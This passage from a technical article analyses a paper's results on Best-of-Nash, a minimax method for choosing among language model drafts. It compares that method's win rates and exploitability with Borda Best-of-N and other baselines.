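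Most of that gain comes from choosing among 64 drafts, which a best response does too. Another test compared ordinary best-of-n sampling, using a reward model that scored each answer separately, with Best-of-Nash, using a judge that compared answers in pairs. Both judges were built from the same 4-billion-parameter model and trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. With 128 drafts, best-of-n won 64.0% of the time and Best-of-Nash won 68.0%, up from 47.0% for a single draw. The 4-point difference could come from the minimax mixture or from the pairwise judge, because both changed at once.

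Hosseini and colleagues also compared Best-of-Nash with Nash-MD-PG on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning with Nash-MD-PG raised the win rate from 34.2% to 41.5% (the paper's text gives 40.5%), while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% without training. Both methods aim for a minimax policy, so the experiment compares two ways of approximating one.

### Best average against minimax mixture

An appendix to the paper has the comparison that matters most here. Borda Best-of-N uses the same 64 drafts and the same estimated matrix as Best-of-Nash, but it picks the draft with the highest average win probability against the others. That draft is the best response to the sampled base policy. The win rates against the datasets' fixed answers were:

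| Dataset | Single draw | Borda Best-of-N | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Best-of-Nash was ahead on all three datasets, by 1.0, 0.9 and 3.1 points. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate can be as high as 5 points. Both methods chose from the same kind of drafts, which probably reduces the error of the difference, but gaps of one point are still weak evidence. Nash Mirror Descent won 73.1%, 67.8% and 46.7%, and was no better than Borda Best-of-N on HelpSteer2.

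In the running example, which has a cycle, Borda Best-of-N wins more often against the reference than Best-of-Nash does, but it is easier for other opponents to beat. With 64 draws from the reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an accurate judge, Best-of-Nash gives almost exactly the balanced mixture, which wins 50.0% against the reference and has practically zero exploitability. Borda Best-of-N answers C about 74% of the time and A about 26%, depending on how many copies of B are in the sample. It wins 54.6% against the reference, but an opponent that always answers B beats it 57.9% of the time.

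The datasets' fixed answers are a third opponent, separate from the base model and the strongest opponent. A policy's win rate against them reflects its general quality, so the experiment doesn't measure either method's worst-case loss.

Hosseini and colleagues explain the similar results by checking the sampled matrices. In 73.8% of the samples of 64 responses, the Borda winner beat every other response, so the minimax mixture consisted of that response alone and the extra calculation did not change the answer. They correctly argue that this agreement comes from the structure of the data and does not make the minimax calculation redundant, since Borda Best-of-N has no guarantee in the other samples.

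The other 26.2% of samples do not necessarily contain cycles. Some may have a Condorcet winner that a different response outscored on average, as Y outscored X against most references in the earlier example. In either case, some response in the sample beats or ties the Borda winner.

The 73.8% figure also bounds the exploitability of Borda Best-of-N. An opponent that can give any of the 64 drafts and knows the preference model's estimates wins at most half the time on 73.8% of the samples and at most 100% of the time on the rest. Its win rate is therefore at most 0.738 × 50% + 0.262 × 100% = 63.1%, an exploitability of at most 13.1 points. If all the remaining samples were like the 2/3 cycle, the opponent would win 54.4%, an exploitability of 4.4 points. Narrower losses would make the exploitability smaller still. The paper's matrices already contain the margins, so computing the largest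 win probability against each Borda winner would need no new comparisons.
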